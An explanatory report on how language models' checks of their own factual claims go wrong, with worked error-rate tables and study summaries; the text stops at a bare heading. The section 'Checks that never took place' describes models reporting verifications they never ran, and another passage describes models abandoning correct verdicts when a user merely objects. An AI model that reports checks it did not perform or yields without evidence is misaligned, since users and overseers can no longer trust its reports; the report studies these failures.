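# Errors in an AI model's checks of its own claims: how they arise, how to measure them and how to correct the record

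## Claims, checks and the two kinds of error

A language model is an AI system that generates text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Much of that text states facts, and some of the statements are false, so developers and users often have the model check its own work. The model may search the web, look up a source, repeat a calculation or just reread the statement, and then it reports whether the statement is true. This check can also be wrong, either by rejecting a true statement or by approving a false one. How often the check is wrong is a separate question from how often the model's original statements are false.

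In this report, a claim is a single factual statement by the model, which may be true or false. A check is a procedure that gathers or consults evidence about a claim and ends in a verdict. The verdict is a pass if the checker judges the claim true, a flag if it judges the claim false, and "no verdict" if it reaches neither judgement.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates both kinds of checking error with the capital of France. A checker raises a false alarm if it flags "The capital of France is Paris" and misses an error if it passes "The capital of France is London". The paper also compares how well a model produces facts with how well it checks them. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores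 and rejected 88% of the false ones. However, the researchers supplied the false scores, and models pass many of their own errors, so the 88% may overstate how well GPT-5.4 would catch its own mistakes.

A check that returns "no verdict" has not flagged the claim as wrong. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared a model-written autobiography with the documents of the life it described, one day at a time for 366 days. Of those days, 96.7% failed verification, but the documents contradicted only 5.2%. The rest were unproven, and an event that nobody wrote down may still have happened. A check can also return "no verdict" when it has the evidence it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed 293 claims through an automated fact-checker. In the condition where evidence was easy to find, the fact-checker using its standard search procedure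 marked 34 claims "not enough information" even though they had a definite answer. For 33 of them, the model judging the claim had already received the complete evidence.

How an evaluator counts cases with no verdict can change a checker's score a good deal. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) scored their own tool in two ways in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. The tool caught 82.0% of the bad references when they counted every "no verdict" as a pass, and 99.2% when they left those cases out.

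Scoring a checker requires knowing which claims are true. Usually we have only a reference label, the best available independent judgement of whether a claim is true. The idea comes from medicine. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method without error.

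The harder requirement is that reference labels be made independently of the test. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for detecting a dental disease, finds that reporting guidelines cover how researchers made their labels but not whether they made them independently of the test. A study can satisfy every item even if experts made the labels from the same images the software analyzed. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* acknowledges a similar circularity, because it measures a language model's inventions using labels that a language model originally assigned.

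### One thousand claims

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and the reference labels are all correct. A checker either passes or flags each claim. It flags 5% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones.

| | Pass | Flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 855 correct passes | 45 false alarms | 900 |
| False claims | 40 misses | 60 detections | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

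The model is wrong in 100 of its 1,000 claims, so claim error is 10%. The checker is wrong in 85 of its 1,000 checks, so checker error is 8.5%. Those 85 errors comprise 45 false alarms (true claims it flagged) and 40 misses (false claims it passed). The two rates are close, but they measure different things, and only the 40 misses count toward both. A reader who trusts every pass will believe those 40 false claims. If the system deletes whatever the checker flags, the reader loses 45 true statements.

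All the other rates come from the same table.

| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy (θ) | share of claims that are true | 900/1,000 = 90% |
| Pass rate (p) | share of claims that the checker passes | 895/1,000 = 89.5% |
| Detection rate (d) | share of false claims that the checker flags | 60/100 = 60% |
| Miss rate (1 − d) | share of false claims that the checker passes | 40/100 = 40% |
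| False-alarm rate (f) | share of true claims that the checker flags | 45/900 = 5% |
| Flag precision | share of flagged claims that are false | 60/105 = 57% |
| Pass reliability | share of passed claims that are true | 855/895 = 95.5% |

People easily confuse detection rate with flag precision because both have the 60 detections as their numerator. Detection rate is the share of false claims that the checker flags, while flag precision is the share of flags that fall on false claims. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, 45 of the 105 flags here fall on true claims, because there are nine times as many true claims as false ones.

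Without reference labels, only the bottom row of the first table is visible: 895 passes and 105 flags. An audit of a sample can supply estimates of the rest. Lacking one, an observer may be tempted to take the pass rate for the model's accuracy, and in this example would come out almost right, at 89.5% against a true 90%. That is close to a coincidence. The 40 misses push the pass rate up, the 45 false alarms push it down, and the two nearly cancel. In general

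p = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)(1 − d),

where the first term counts the true claims that pass and the second the false claims that pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relation to show that the pass rate overstates accuracy below a certain level and understates it above. The two errors cancel exactly where θ = (1 − d)/(1 − d + f). With the example's checker that is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%, and the model's 90% sits right beside it. Give the same checker a model whose claims are only half true and the pass rate is 67.5%, which is 17.5 points too generous.

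### Why a single error figure misleads

Checker error is an average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, weighted by the shares of true and false claims. Its weakness, which the single figure of 8.5% doesn't show, is that it changes with the mix of claims even if the checker treats each kind of claim exactly as before. The figures below give the checker error for different shares of false claims, with d fixed at 60% and f at 5%.

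| False claims | Misses per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Checker error | Error of passing everything | Flag precision | Pass reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 49 | 5.7% | 2% | 20% | 99% |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 8.5% | 10% | 57% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 200 | 25 | 22.5% | 50% | 92% | 70% |

The column for passing everything gives a baseline for comparison. A checker that approves every claim unread is right 90% of the time when 10% of claims are false, and Davidson and colleagues subtract this kind of baseline before they credit a model with any skill at verification. By that measure, the example's checker gains 1.5 points, although it catches 60 of the 100 false claims. When only 2% of claims are false, it makes more errors than approving everything would. It may still be worth running in that case if catching 12 false claims justifies 49 false alarms, but the overall error figure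 doesn't show whether it does.

When the share of false claims changes, one checker's error rate can rise while another's falls. *Beyond accuracy* (Habibzadeh, 2026) gives an example with two invented medical tests, where illness takes the place of a false claim. Test A has d = 95% and f = 20%, and Test B has d = 80% and f = 5%. When 20% of the people tested are ill, A errs on 17% of them and B on 8%. When 30% are ill, A improves to 15.5% and B worsens to 9.5%. Subtracting f from d gives a figure that doesn't depend on how many people are ill, known in medicine as Youden's index. Both tests score 0.75 on it, so it doesn't show a doctor which test misses more illness and which leads to more needless treatment.

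So d and f should be reported separately. Kim and colleagues do this for reference checkers and call the two rates prevalence-independent because they do not depend on how many references are bad. Flag precision does, and if 2% of references are bad, which they consider realistic for a conference, even the independent checker with the highest flag precision reaches only about 16%.

The values of d and f do not depend on the mix, but they can vary with the kind of claim, so a pair of values describes a checker only on a particular kind of claim. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that the corresponding medical rates vary with the setting and with how patients present. In the main test that Kim and colleagues ran, which drew mostly on papers from 2021 to 2023, GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the genuine references, compared with 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports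 that wrong answers from stronger models were harder for checkers to reject, as these models' mistakes tend to sit inside coherent reasoning.

### Other names for the same rates

Statisticians call one of the two classes "positive", but papers on checking differ on which one. In medicine, patients who have the disease are the positives, and Kim and colleagues follow this convention by calling fabricated references positive. Much work on language models instead calls correct answers positive. Lee and colleagues do this, as do *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which studies models as checkers of solutions, and *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check the work of AI agents.

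| Source | "Positive" means | Its equivalent of d | Its equivalent of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bossuyt and colleagues | has the disease | sensitivity | 1 − specificity |
| Kim and colleagues | fabricated or faulty reference | detection rate | false-positive rate |
| Lee and colleagues | correct response | specificity | 1 − sensitivity |
| *When Does Verification Pay Off?* | correct solution | 1 − false-positive rate | 1 − true-positive rate |
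| *Variation in Verification* | correct response | true-negative rate | 1 − true-positive rate |
| *VerifierBench* | case that should pass | true-negative rate | 1 − true-positive rate |

"False-positive rate" is the most confusing term because sources define it differently. Kim and colleagues use it for the share of true claims that the checker flags, which would be 5% for the 1,000 claims above. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* uses it for the share of false claims that the checker passes, which would be 40%. Habibzadeh divides the false alarms by the total number tested, which would give 4.5%. Below, d and f always have the meanings in the table of rates, and other authors' figures are converted to match.

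### A correct verdict from a worthless check

Whether a verdict is correct is separate from whether the check behind it was any good. Suppose a traveller has written in her diary that her train leaves at 10:15, and a friend asks her to check. She rereads the diary and reports that the time is right. The train does leave at 10:15, so her verdict is correct, but the check was worthless because the diary entry would have been the same even if the train left at a different time.

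A check is sound if the checker ran it as reported and its evidence supports the verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. The traveller's check would have been sound if she had consulted the railway's current timetable, even if a misprint in it had led her to the wrong time. The procedure in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) issues a certificate with each decided verdict. The paper similarly states that the certificate records why the procedure permits the verdict but does not prove the verdict true.

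The two-by-two table does not show any of this. Nobody can tell from the 855 correct passes how many of those checks were sound, and a checker that passed every claim without reading it would have 900 correct passes. Benchmarks that score evidence are meant to address this. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) notes that they typically require adequate evidence as well as the correct verdict, whereas plain accuracy gives full credit for a lucky guess.

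Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) measured the correctness of verdicts and the soundness of the reasoning behind them separately in *Beyond Verdicts*. They gave three models 84 false health claims that each misrepresented a scientific study, then split the explanations for correct verdicts into individual lines of reasoning. For GPT-5, 18.3% of these lines failed, either because the study did not support them or because they were not enough to justify the verdict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rate, 13.1%, but reached the correct verdict on only 44.6% of the claims, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5. Small differences in failure rate mean little, because a single author re-checked the disputed lines of reasoning and knew which model had written them.

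With no study to read, GPT-5 judged 84.9% of the claims incorrect, a better score than it got with the full text. Its training data may have included published reviews of these claims, or it may lean towards "incorrect" when a health claim looks doubtful. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because all 84 claims were false. A program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%, and f cannot be computed without true claims.

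A checker can also return a verdict without having completed the check. *VerifierBench* does not count a crash or a time-out as a valid decision, but it does count a "fail" returned by a checking program that has caught its own internal error. That verdict is correct if the work under review happens to be bad.

A check can also reach the wrong verdict from the right evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues traced one such case, the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The system retrieved a sentence saying that the holiday does honour those contributions. The judging model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", so the false claim was not flagged.

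## How a model's check goes wrong, step by step

In the Labor Day case, the check failed only when the judging model entered its verdict, but most of the steps that can fail come earlier. A checker has to isolate the claim, choose what to test, find evidence, read it, compare it with the claim, give a verdict and report it. One mistake can also lead to later ones, as Hou, Pitre and colleagues observed in failed runs of AI agents (*EDGE*, 2026).

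### One false figure, followed through a check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. One was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (Full Fact, 2026) found many of the answers reliable, and most of the chatbots got the small-boats question right. But on 4 August, Google's Gemini answered 12,210.

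A Turkish news story about the report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), explains how the fact-checkers traced the number. Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals recorded in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was right, but the total included 1 August, so the result covered January to June plus one day in August. The Home Office figure for the six months was 11,884, according to Jones and Thompson's *Channel crossings by migrants down 41% in first half of 2026* (2026), so Gemini's answer was 326 too high.

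A checker that receives Gemini's answer must first isolate the claim that 12,210 people came to the UK by small boat between January and June 2026. Errors at this step usually come from dropping one of the claim's conditions. If the checker drops the period, it may compare 12,210 with the total for the year so far and flag the figure as too low. The verdict would be correct, since the claim is false, but the check would be unsound. Full Fact saw chatbots make a similar error when answering questions, as several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

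In mathematics, isolating the claim can mean translating it into a formal language, and the translation can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors made by the programs and models that score a language model's answers during training. They point out that Lean, a program that verifies proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Even the simpler job of pulling the final answer out of a longer response can shift a model's score on a set of competition problems by up to 10 points.

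The checker then has to choose what to test, and this is the step where it is most likely to miss the error in Gemini's figure. An obvious test is to redo the subtraction, which gives 12,210 again, so the checker passes a false claim. The arithmetic is right, but redoing it only tests whether Gemini subtracted correctly, and the claim is about how many people arrived in six months. A better test would be to find out which days the 14,526 covers, or to look up the half-year total directly.

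Software tests have the same weakness, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the original tests for a set of programming exercises accepted 15.3% of the samples that a more extensive set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the stricter tests had also rejected correct ones.

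If the checker does look for a published total, it has to find the right one, and searches often turn up outdated evidence. When Full Fact asked chatbots how much money asylum seekers receive, several gave a weekly rate of £8.86, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. A checker that relied on a page with the old rate would pass £8.86 and flag £9.95 as an error.

The source may also be worthless. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Gemini models, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok about claims that its reporters were about to debunk. One question was whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, linking to fake news articles as evidence. A checker can also go wrong when it finds nothing, for instance by treating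 a reference's absence from one database as proof that someone made it up.

Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The trial's cases are therefore more useful for illustrating how a check can fail than for estimating how often the consumer products fail.

Once the checker has a document, it must work out whether the document supports the claim. Grok cited a notice about a lease from Manchester City Council as evidence that preparations for "Number 10 North" had begun before Andy Burnham, now the prime minister, was elected to Parliament. The notice was real but unrelated. A study by University College London and UNESCO suggests that models in general find this kind of reading difficult. According to the Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности,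 если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the researchers tested 33 models on climate science. The leading models scored about 90% on most of the knowledge tests. When models had to decide whether scientific evidence supported or contradicted a claim, the best scored only about 70% and the worst below 40%.

A checker can easily tell that a claim of 12,210 arrivals doesn't match evidence of 11,884, but the comparison is harder if the model wrote "about 12,000", which most readers would accept. The checker needs a rule for how close the numbers must be, and it will flag true claims if the rule is too strict or pass false ones if it is too loose. Programs that compare mathematical answers show how much this choice matters. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms, as one might write 1/2 for 0.5. Four configurations of widely used checkers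 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, so it would have passed a claim of 11,885 arrivals.

The verdict should then follow from the comparison, but a model may change it for no good reason. In another part of the climate study, researchers asked 15 models to judge common misconceptions and then argued with them. Accuracy fell by 30–35% after several rounds. In most cases the first objection, which was just "I don't think that's right", was enough to change the verdict. If a user said the same about a flag on the 12,210 figure, the checker would have no new evidence, but it might well change the flag to a pass.

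Finally, the checker reports what it did. It can shorten "the subtraction is correct" to "verified", and the reader then can't tell that nobody checked the dates. Citations don't necessarily help. In The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the start-up Forum AI, which tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news, reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding depends on a checker that may also make errors.

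### Checks that never took place

A model can also report a check that it did not run. A language model generates the sentence "I looked this up and it is correct" the same way it generates any other, and can do so without having searched for anything. The sentence is then a false claim about the model's own actions. The fact the model claims to have checked may still be true, which makes the false report hard for a reader to spot.

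In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT may have described a comparison it never made. Asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, it replied that the video "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024" and named a street in Tel Aviv. There was no such match. Responding to the trial, OpenAI said it mattered that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. The answer alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT opened the video and compared it badly, or never opened it and so had nothing to compare.

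A tool log, the surrounding software's record of each search, page opened and calculation run, could help distinguish these cases. If the log shows that ChatGPT retrieved neither the video nor the N12 footage, then ChatGPT invented the match. If it shows that ChatGPT retrieved both, the material was available, but ChatGPT may still have read it poorly. Logs are of little help with checks that need no tool, such as rereading a passage already in the conversation, so an outsider has to rely on the model's own account of them.

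Results can look ordinary even when some of the checks never took place. In the example of 1,000 claims, suppose the checker skipped 200, of which 180 were true and 20 were false, and reported that all 200 passed.

| | Check run | Check reported but not run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims passed | 675 | 180 | 855 |
| True claims flagged | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| False claims passed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
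| False claims flagged | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The totals match the original example, so d is still 60% and f is still 5%. But among the claims it really checked, the model caught 60 of 80 false ones, or 75%, and flagged 6.25% of the true ones. Of the claims it passed after running the check, 97% were true. Of those it passed without running it, 90% were true, the same as the share of all claims that were true to begin with.

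Half of the checker's 40 misses come from checks that it never ran, so a better search engine would not prevent them. If the checker ran the missing 200 checks and performed as it did on the others, it would catch another 15 false claims and raise about 11 more false alarms.

### Is checking easier than answering?

GPT-5.4's results on the 2013 basketball games seem to support the common assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding one. It recalled half of the scores but judged 84% of them correctly on average. Part of this gap comes from the format, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. Youden's index (d − f), which is 0 for a guesser, corrects for this. GPT-5.4's index is 0.68, so it still did better at checking than at recall, but by a smaller margin.

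Davidson and colleagues wanted to know where this advantage comes from. They could not tell how often a real fact had appeared in a model's training data, so they invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They wrote ten phrasings of each and trained eight open models from four families on these sentences. As training went on, they tested whether the models could supply the answer, confirm the correct one and reject a wrong one. The training text contained none of these questions.

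In all four families, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could recognise the cure for the disease well above chance but almost never name it. More training usually closed the gap, though not in Microsoft's smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. The paper likens this to human memory, in which picking a name from a list is a different task from recalling it. A yes or no is also much shorter than a name, which the model must generate piece by piece.

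The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested commercial models on real data from 2002 to 2024. When a subject had little coverage, the models could neither produce the facts nor verify them. With more coverage they could verify the facts but not produce them, and with a great deal they could do both. The models reached this last stage earliest for stock market prices and never fully reached it for winning lottery numbers. These findings concern memory for simple facts, and the study did not test models that look things up.

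*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports the opposite. In its tests of multiple-choice reasoning, programming and problems with several steps, models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and they overlooked small errors in solutions that were otherwise right.

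Both findings can be true because the two studies give the checker different tasks. A model with even a faint memory of the right basketball score may detect a wrong one. A long solution is harder to check because it can have a single wrong step among twenty. The solver can choose a familiar method, but the checker has to follow someone else's and find the error. Wei similarly notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

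*When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that logic and mathematics are easier to verify than factual recall. This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models check facts better than they recall them, because the paper compares different kinds of task, whereas Davidson and colleagues compare two ways of asking about the same fact. A checker can redo a sum, but without access to sources it can only compare a basketball score with its memory, which may have produced the error. So a model may recognise scores better than it recalls them and still be worse at checking scores than sums.

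*Variation in Verification* found that a model's skill at checking generally rises with its skill at answering, and that checkers certify correct answers more reliably when the problems are easy. The link between the two skills is too loose to replace measuring how well a model checks. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models verified more accurately when they had explicit criteria. For the small-boats figure, one such criterion would be whether the total covers exactly the period in the claim.

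### When the facts change

Davidson and colleagues also tested what happens when a fact changes. They took models that had learned the invented facts, replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one, and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models soon gave the new one and almost never the old one, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they answered yes to both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

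The likely cause is that the new text didn't include a statement that the old answer was wrong. Ordinary articles about a new prime minister likewise name the person who holds the office but seldom mention that the previous one no longer does. A model trained on them might answer "Who is the prime minister?" correctly and still answer yes if someone named the predecessor and asked whether he was prime minister.

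To look for this in commercial models, the researchers named a wrong song and asked whether it had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, in a certain week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected the wrong song less often when it had held that position in a nearby week than when it was a random song from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs one week away and shrank towards five weeks. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts. GPT-5.4 accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later weeks, as one would expect if old answers survive. Gemini 3 Flash confused earlier and later weeks about equally, which could simply reflect a vague memory for dates.

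A model can accept two incompatible answers even when nothing has changed. Davidson and colleagues work out how GPT-5.4 would judge two people's conflicting scores for a 2013 basketball game, one of which is correct. It would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. Someone who asked only about the wrong score would not find out that the model also accepted the correct one.

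In the experiment with invented facts, the open question would have exposed the outdated answer, because the models had stopped producing it. An open question won't always work, though. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek's chatbot told Full Fact that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July. Asking the chatbot again from memory might only have produced the same outdated answer. For facts that change, the checker needs a current, dated source.

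### Which way checkers lean

A checker leans towards passing claims if the share of false claims it misses is larger than the share of true claims it flags. The checker in the example leans this way, since it misses 40% of false claims and flags 5% of true ones. Some real checkers lean towards passing claims and others towards flagging them. The table gives three results from Gupta and Joshi's survey, converted to the rates used here, and GPT-5.4's result on basketball scores.

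| Checker | What it judged | Miss rate (1 − d) | False-alarm rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model (not named with the figures) | answers to MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a small model that scores mathematical answers | correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
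| GPT-5.4 | scores of basketball games from 2013 | 12% | 20% |

The rule-based program's only errors are flagging correct answers. Programs of this kind compare an answer with a key and reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. The problem grows when answers are less uniform than in mathematics. On general-science questions, such programs rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty programs, because they examine only some of what a program does. But defective tests can also reject good work. When language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected a repair known to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the type of checker.

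In these measurements, language models mostly lean towards accepting answers, with AceMath-7B-RM as an exception. Its low miss rate may partly reflect the test, since researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, and such errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. The survey includes work published up to September 2026 but does not date each measurement. The results show that models can lean either way, but they are weak evidence of how the newest models would do.

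A single checker's tendency to accept or reject answers can also change with the material. One checker in the survey, which worked without an answer key, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers got stronger. On hard problems answered by strong models, it would therefore reject many correct answers and accept most of the wrong ones.

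The amount of reasoning and the size of the model also affect its checks. With more reasoning before each answer, OpenAI's models in Davidson and colleagues' study accepted more statements, both true and false, while Google's leaned less towards accepting. In smaller versions of the models, the ability to reject false statements declined more than the ability to accept true ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, declined to answer most questions about poorly covered facts, which was sensible because it would nearly always have got them wrong. But when the researchers asked it to verify such facts, it still gave verdicts.

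A checker that leans towards passing claims can still make more false alarms than misses, because true claims usually outnumber false ones. If the unnamed language model in the table checked the 1,000 claims at its listed rates, it would make about 34 misses and 146 false alarms. It may miss more when checking its own claims, because models tend to be more lenient towards their own mistakes, and most of the answers behind these rates came from other models or from the researchers.

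## Why a model tends to pass its own mistakes

A model that checks a claim from memory tends to pass mistakes that came from that memory. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will write this in an answer and probably pass it when checking, because the same false belief produces both the claim and the verdict. If the model has instead learned that the capital is Canberra but writes "Sydney" by a slip, perhaps because the rest of the paragraph is about Sydney, a check is much more likely to catch the mistake, since the model's memory contradicts the claim.

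When a model's claim comes from a false belief, whatever made the claim wrong is also likely to make the model's check of it wrong, so the two errors are dependent.

### Two miss rates

A checking model has two miss rates. Its own-error miss rate is the share of its own false claims that it passes. Its general miss rate is the share it passes when the false claims come from many sources, such as other models, people, and researchers who plant errors in a test. Only the own-error rate matters for self-checking, because the model is then checking only its own claims.

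In the example of 1,000 claims, the 100 false claims are the model's own, so 40% is its own-error miss rate. Suppose the developer had first tried the checker on 100 false claims by other models, and it had missed 25. The developer would expect 25 false claims among 880 passes, or 28 per 1,000 passes. The true number is 40 among 895, or 45 per 1,000.

Suppose 30 of the 100 false claims come from false beliefs that the model relies on again at every check, so it always passes them. The other 70 are slips, and the model misses one in seven of these, or 10. It still passes 40 false claims in total, but another check could catch some of the 10 slips and none of the other 30.

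### Six models judging one another's errors

To compare the two miss rates fairly, researchers need a model to judge its own errors and other models' errors under the same conditions. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about images. Each model answered questions from five collections of medical images, such as what a scan shows or where something appears in it. All six models then judged every wrong answer, each time in a new conversation, with the same instructions and nothing to show which model had written the answer. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers, and each verdict that accepted an answer counted as a miss.

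The researchers fitted a regression to isolate the effect of a model checking an answer it wrote itself. The regression accounts for how lenient each checker is in general, how readily each model's errors pass, and differences between datasets and questions. Comparing pass rates alone would mislead, because some models pass almost everything and some make mistakes that any checker would find plausible.

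They report this effect as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a flag. A ratio of 1 would mean authorship makes no difference. All six models had ratios above 1, ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for Google's MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a checker would pass a wrong answer half the time when another model wrote it, a ratio of 2.32 means it would pass that answer 70% of the time if the answer were its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it would do so 90% of the time.

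The models may simply prefer their own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues checked this with a second test on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favoured their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers by 7 percentage points more. The gap varied widely between models. Google's Gemma-4 favoured its own wrong answers by 36 points and its own correct ones by only 10. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured both by about the same amount, so a general preference for its own answers may explain much of its result. Such a preference raises the miss rate, as a false belief does, but it also lowers the false-alarm rate.

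The researchers also tested whether seeing the first answer sways the checker. They had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. The new attempts corrected only 8% of 1,503 wrong answers, and in about 76% of cases they repeated the original mistake or gave an answer compatible with it. Most of these errors would therefore have come back even if the checker hadn't seen the first answer, which fits a shared false belief or a shared misreading of the image better than undue influence from the first answer.

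*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers a different account, in which plausibility matters more than authorship. When researchers showed a model wrong answers it had not written, it changed 75% of the hard ones, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. The two accounts are compatible. A model usually writes the answer it finds most plausible, so its own mistakes tend to be among the wrong answers it finds hardest to reject.

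### Same model, same family, different family

If shared beliefs cause the problem, a checker should do worse the more closely it resembles the model that made the claim. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this with 21 models from four families (a family is a series from one developer, such as Llama 3 in different sizes). On nine sets of problems, the models checked their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family and solutions from other families.

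The paper measures a checker's usefulness by "verifier gain", which is pass reliability minus claim accuracy. The checker in the example has a gain of 5.5 points, because 95.5% of the claims it passes are true, compared with 90% of all claims. Gains were smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to pass their own wrong solutions. A checker accepted more of another model's wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar in meaning, even if the models came from different families.

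Shared beliefs may not explain all of this. When a strong model checks other families' answers, many of the mistakes come from weaker models and are easier to catch. Jin and colleagues' regression accounts for such differences, but the averages in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* do not.

The paper also suggests that self-checks gain so little partly because some models already check themselves while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model checks as it works, an error that reaches the final answer has already survived one check. Suppose the model in the example checks its draft and removes the 60 false claims it flags. Of the 40 that remain, 30 come from false beliefs and the other 10 are slips. A second check would miss all 30 false beliefs and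 about one of the slips, so the miss rate would rise from 40% to 79% even though the model checks exactly as well as before.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found no single pattern. They collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and the three models then judged the same steps.

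Gemini caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other models' errors. This may reflect dependence between a model's errors and its checks, or Gemini's errors may just have been hard to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on them. GPT-5 was not especially bad at catching its own errors. All three models, including Claude, were best at catching the errors of Claude, the weakest of the three. With only three models and no regression, the study can't separate the effect of authorship from the difficulty of the errors.

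Across all the solutions, GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps and Claude caught 44%. A developer who used Claude to check GPT-5's work for the sake of independence could easily miss more errors than if GPT-5 had checked its own work.

### From images and proofs to factual claims

None of these studies measured how often a model passes its own false statements about the world after looking for evidence, which is what a developer of a fact-checking system would most like to know. Jin and colleagues' models passed 71% of their own wrong answers on average, but these were small models reading medical scans. In a smaller comparison, the miss rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones. The models also had only the image to work from, so the study cannot show how much a search would have helped.

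The mathematics in Hard2Verify also differs from factual claims because a proof lays out its reasoning, so a checker can test each step against the one before. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has no steps to test, and verifying it takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* gives this as the reason factual questions gained less from checking than mathematics and logic did.

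A model that checks facts from memory will therefore probably pass many of its own errors, but the odds ratios from medical images can't be used to estimate how many. Little evidence comes from tasks closer to checking factual claims, but Kim and colleagues found that models had no advantage in catching their own fake citations.

### What repetition buys

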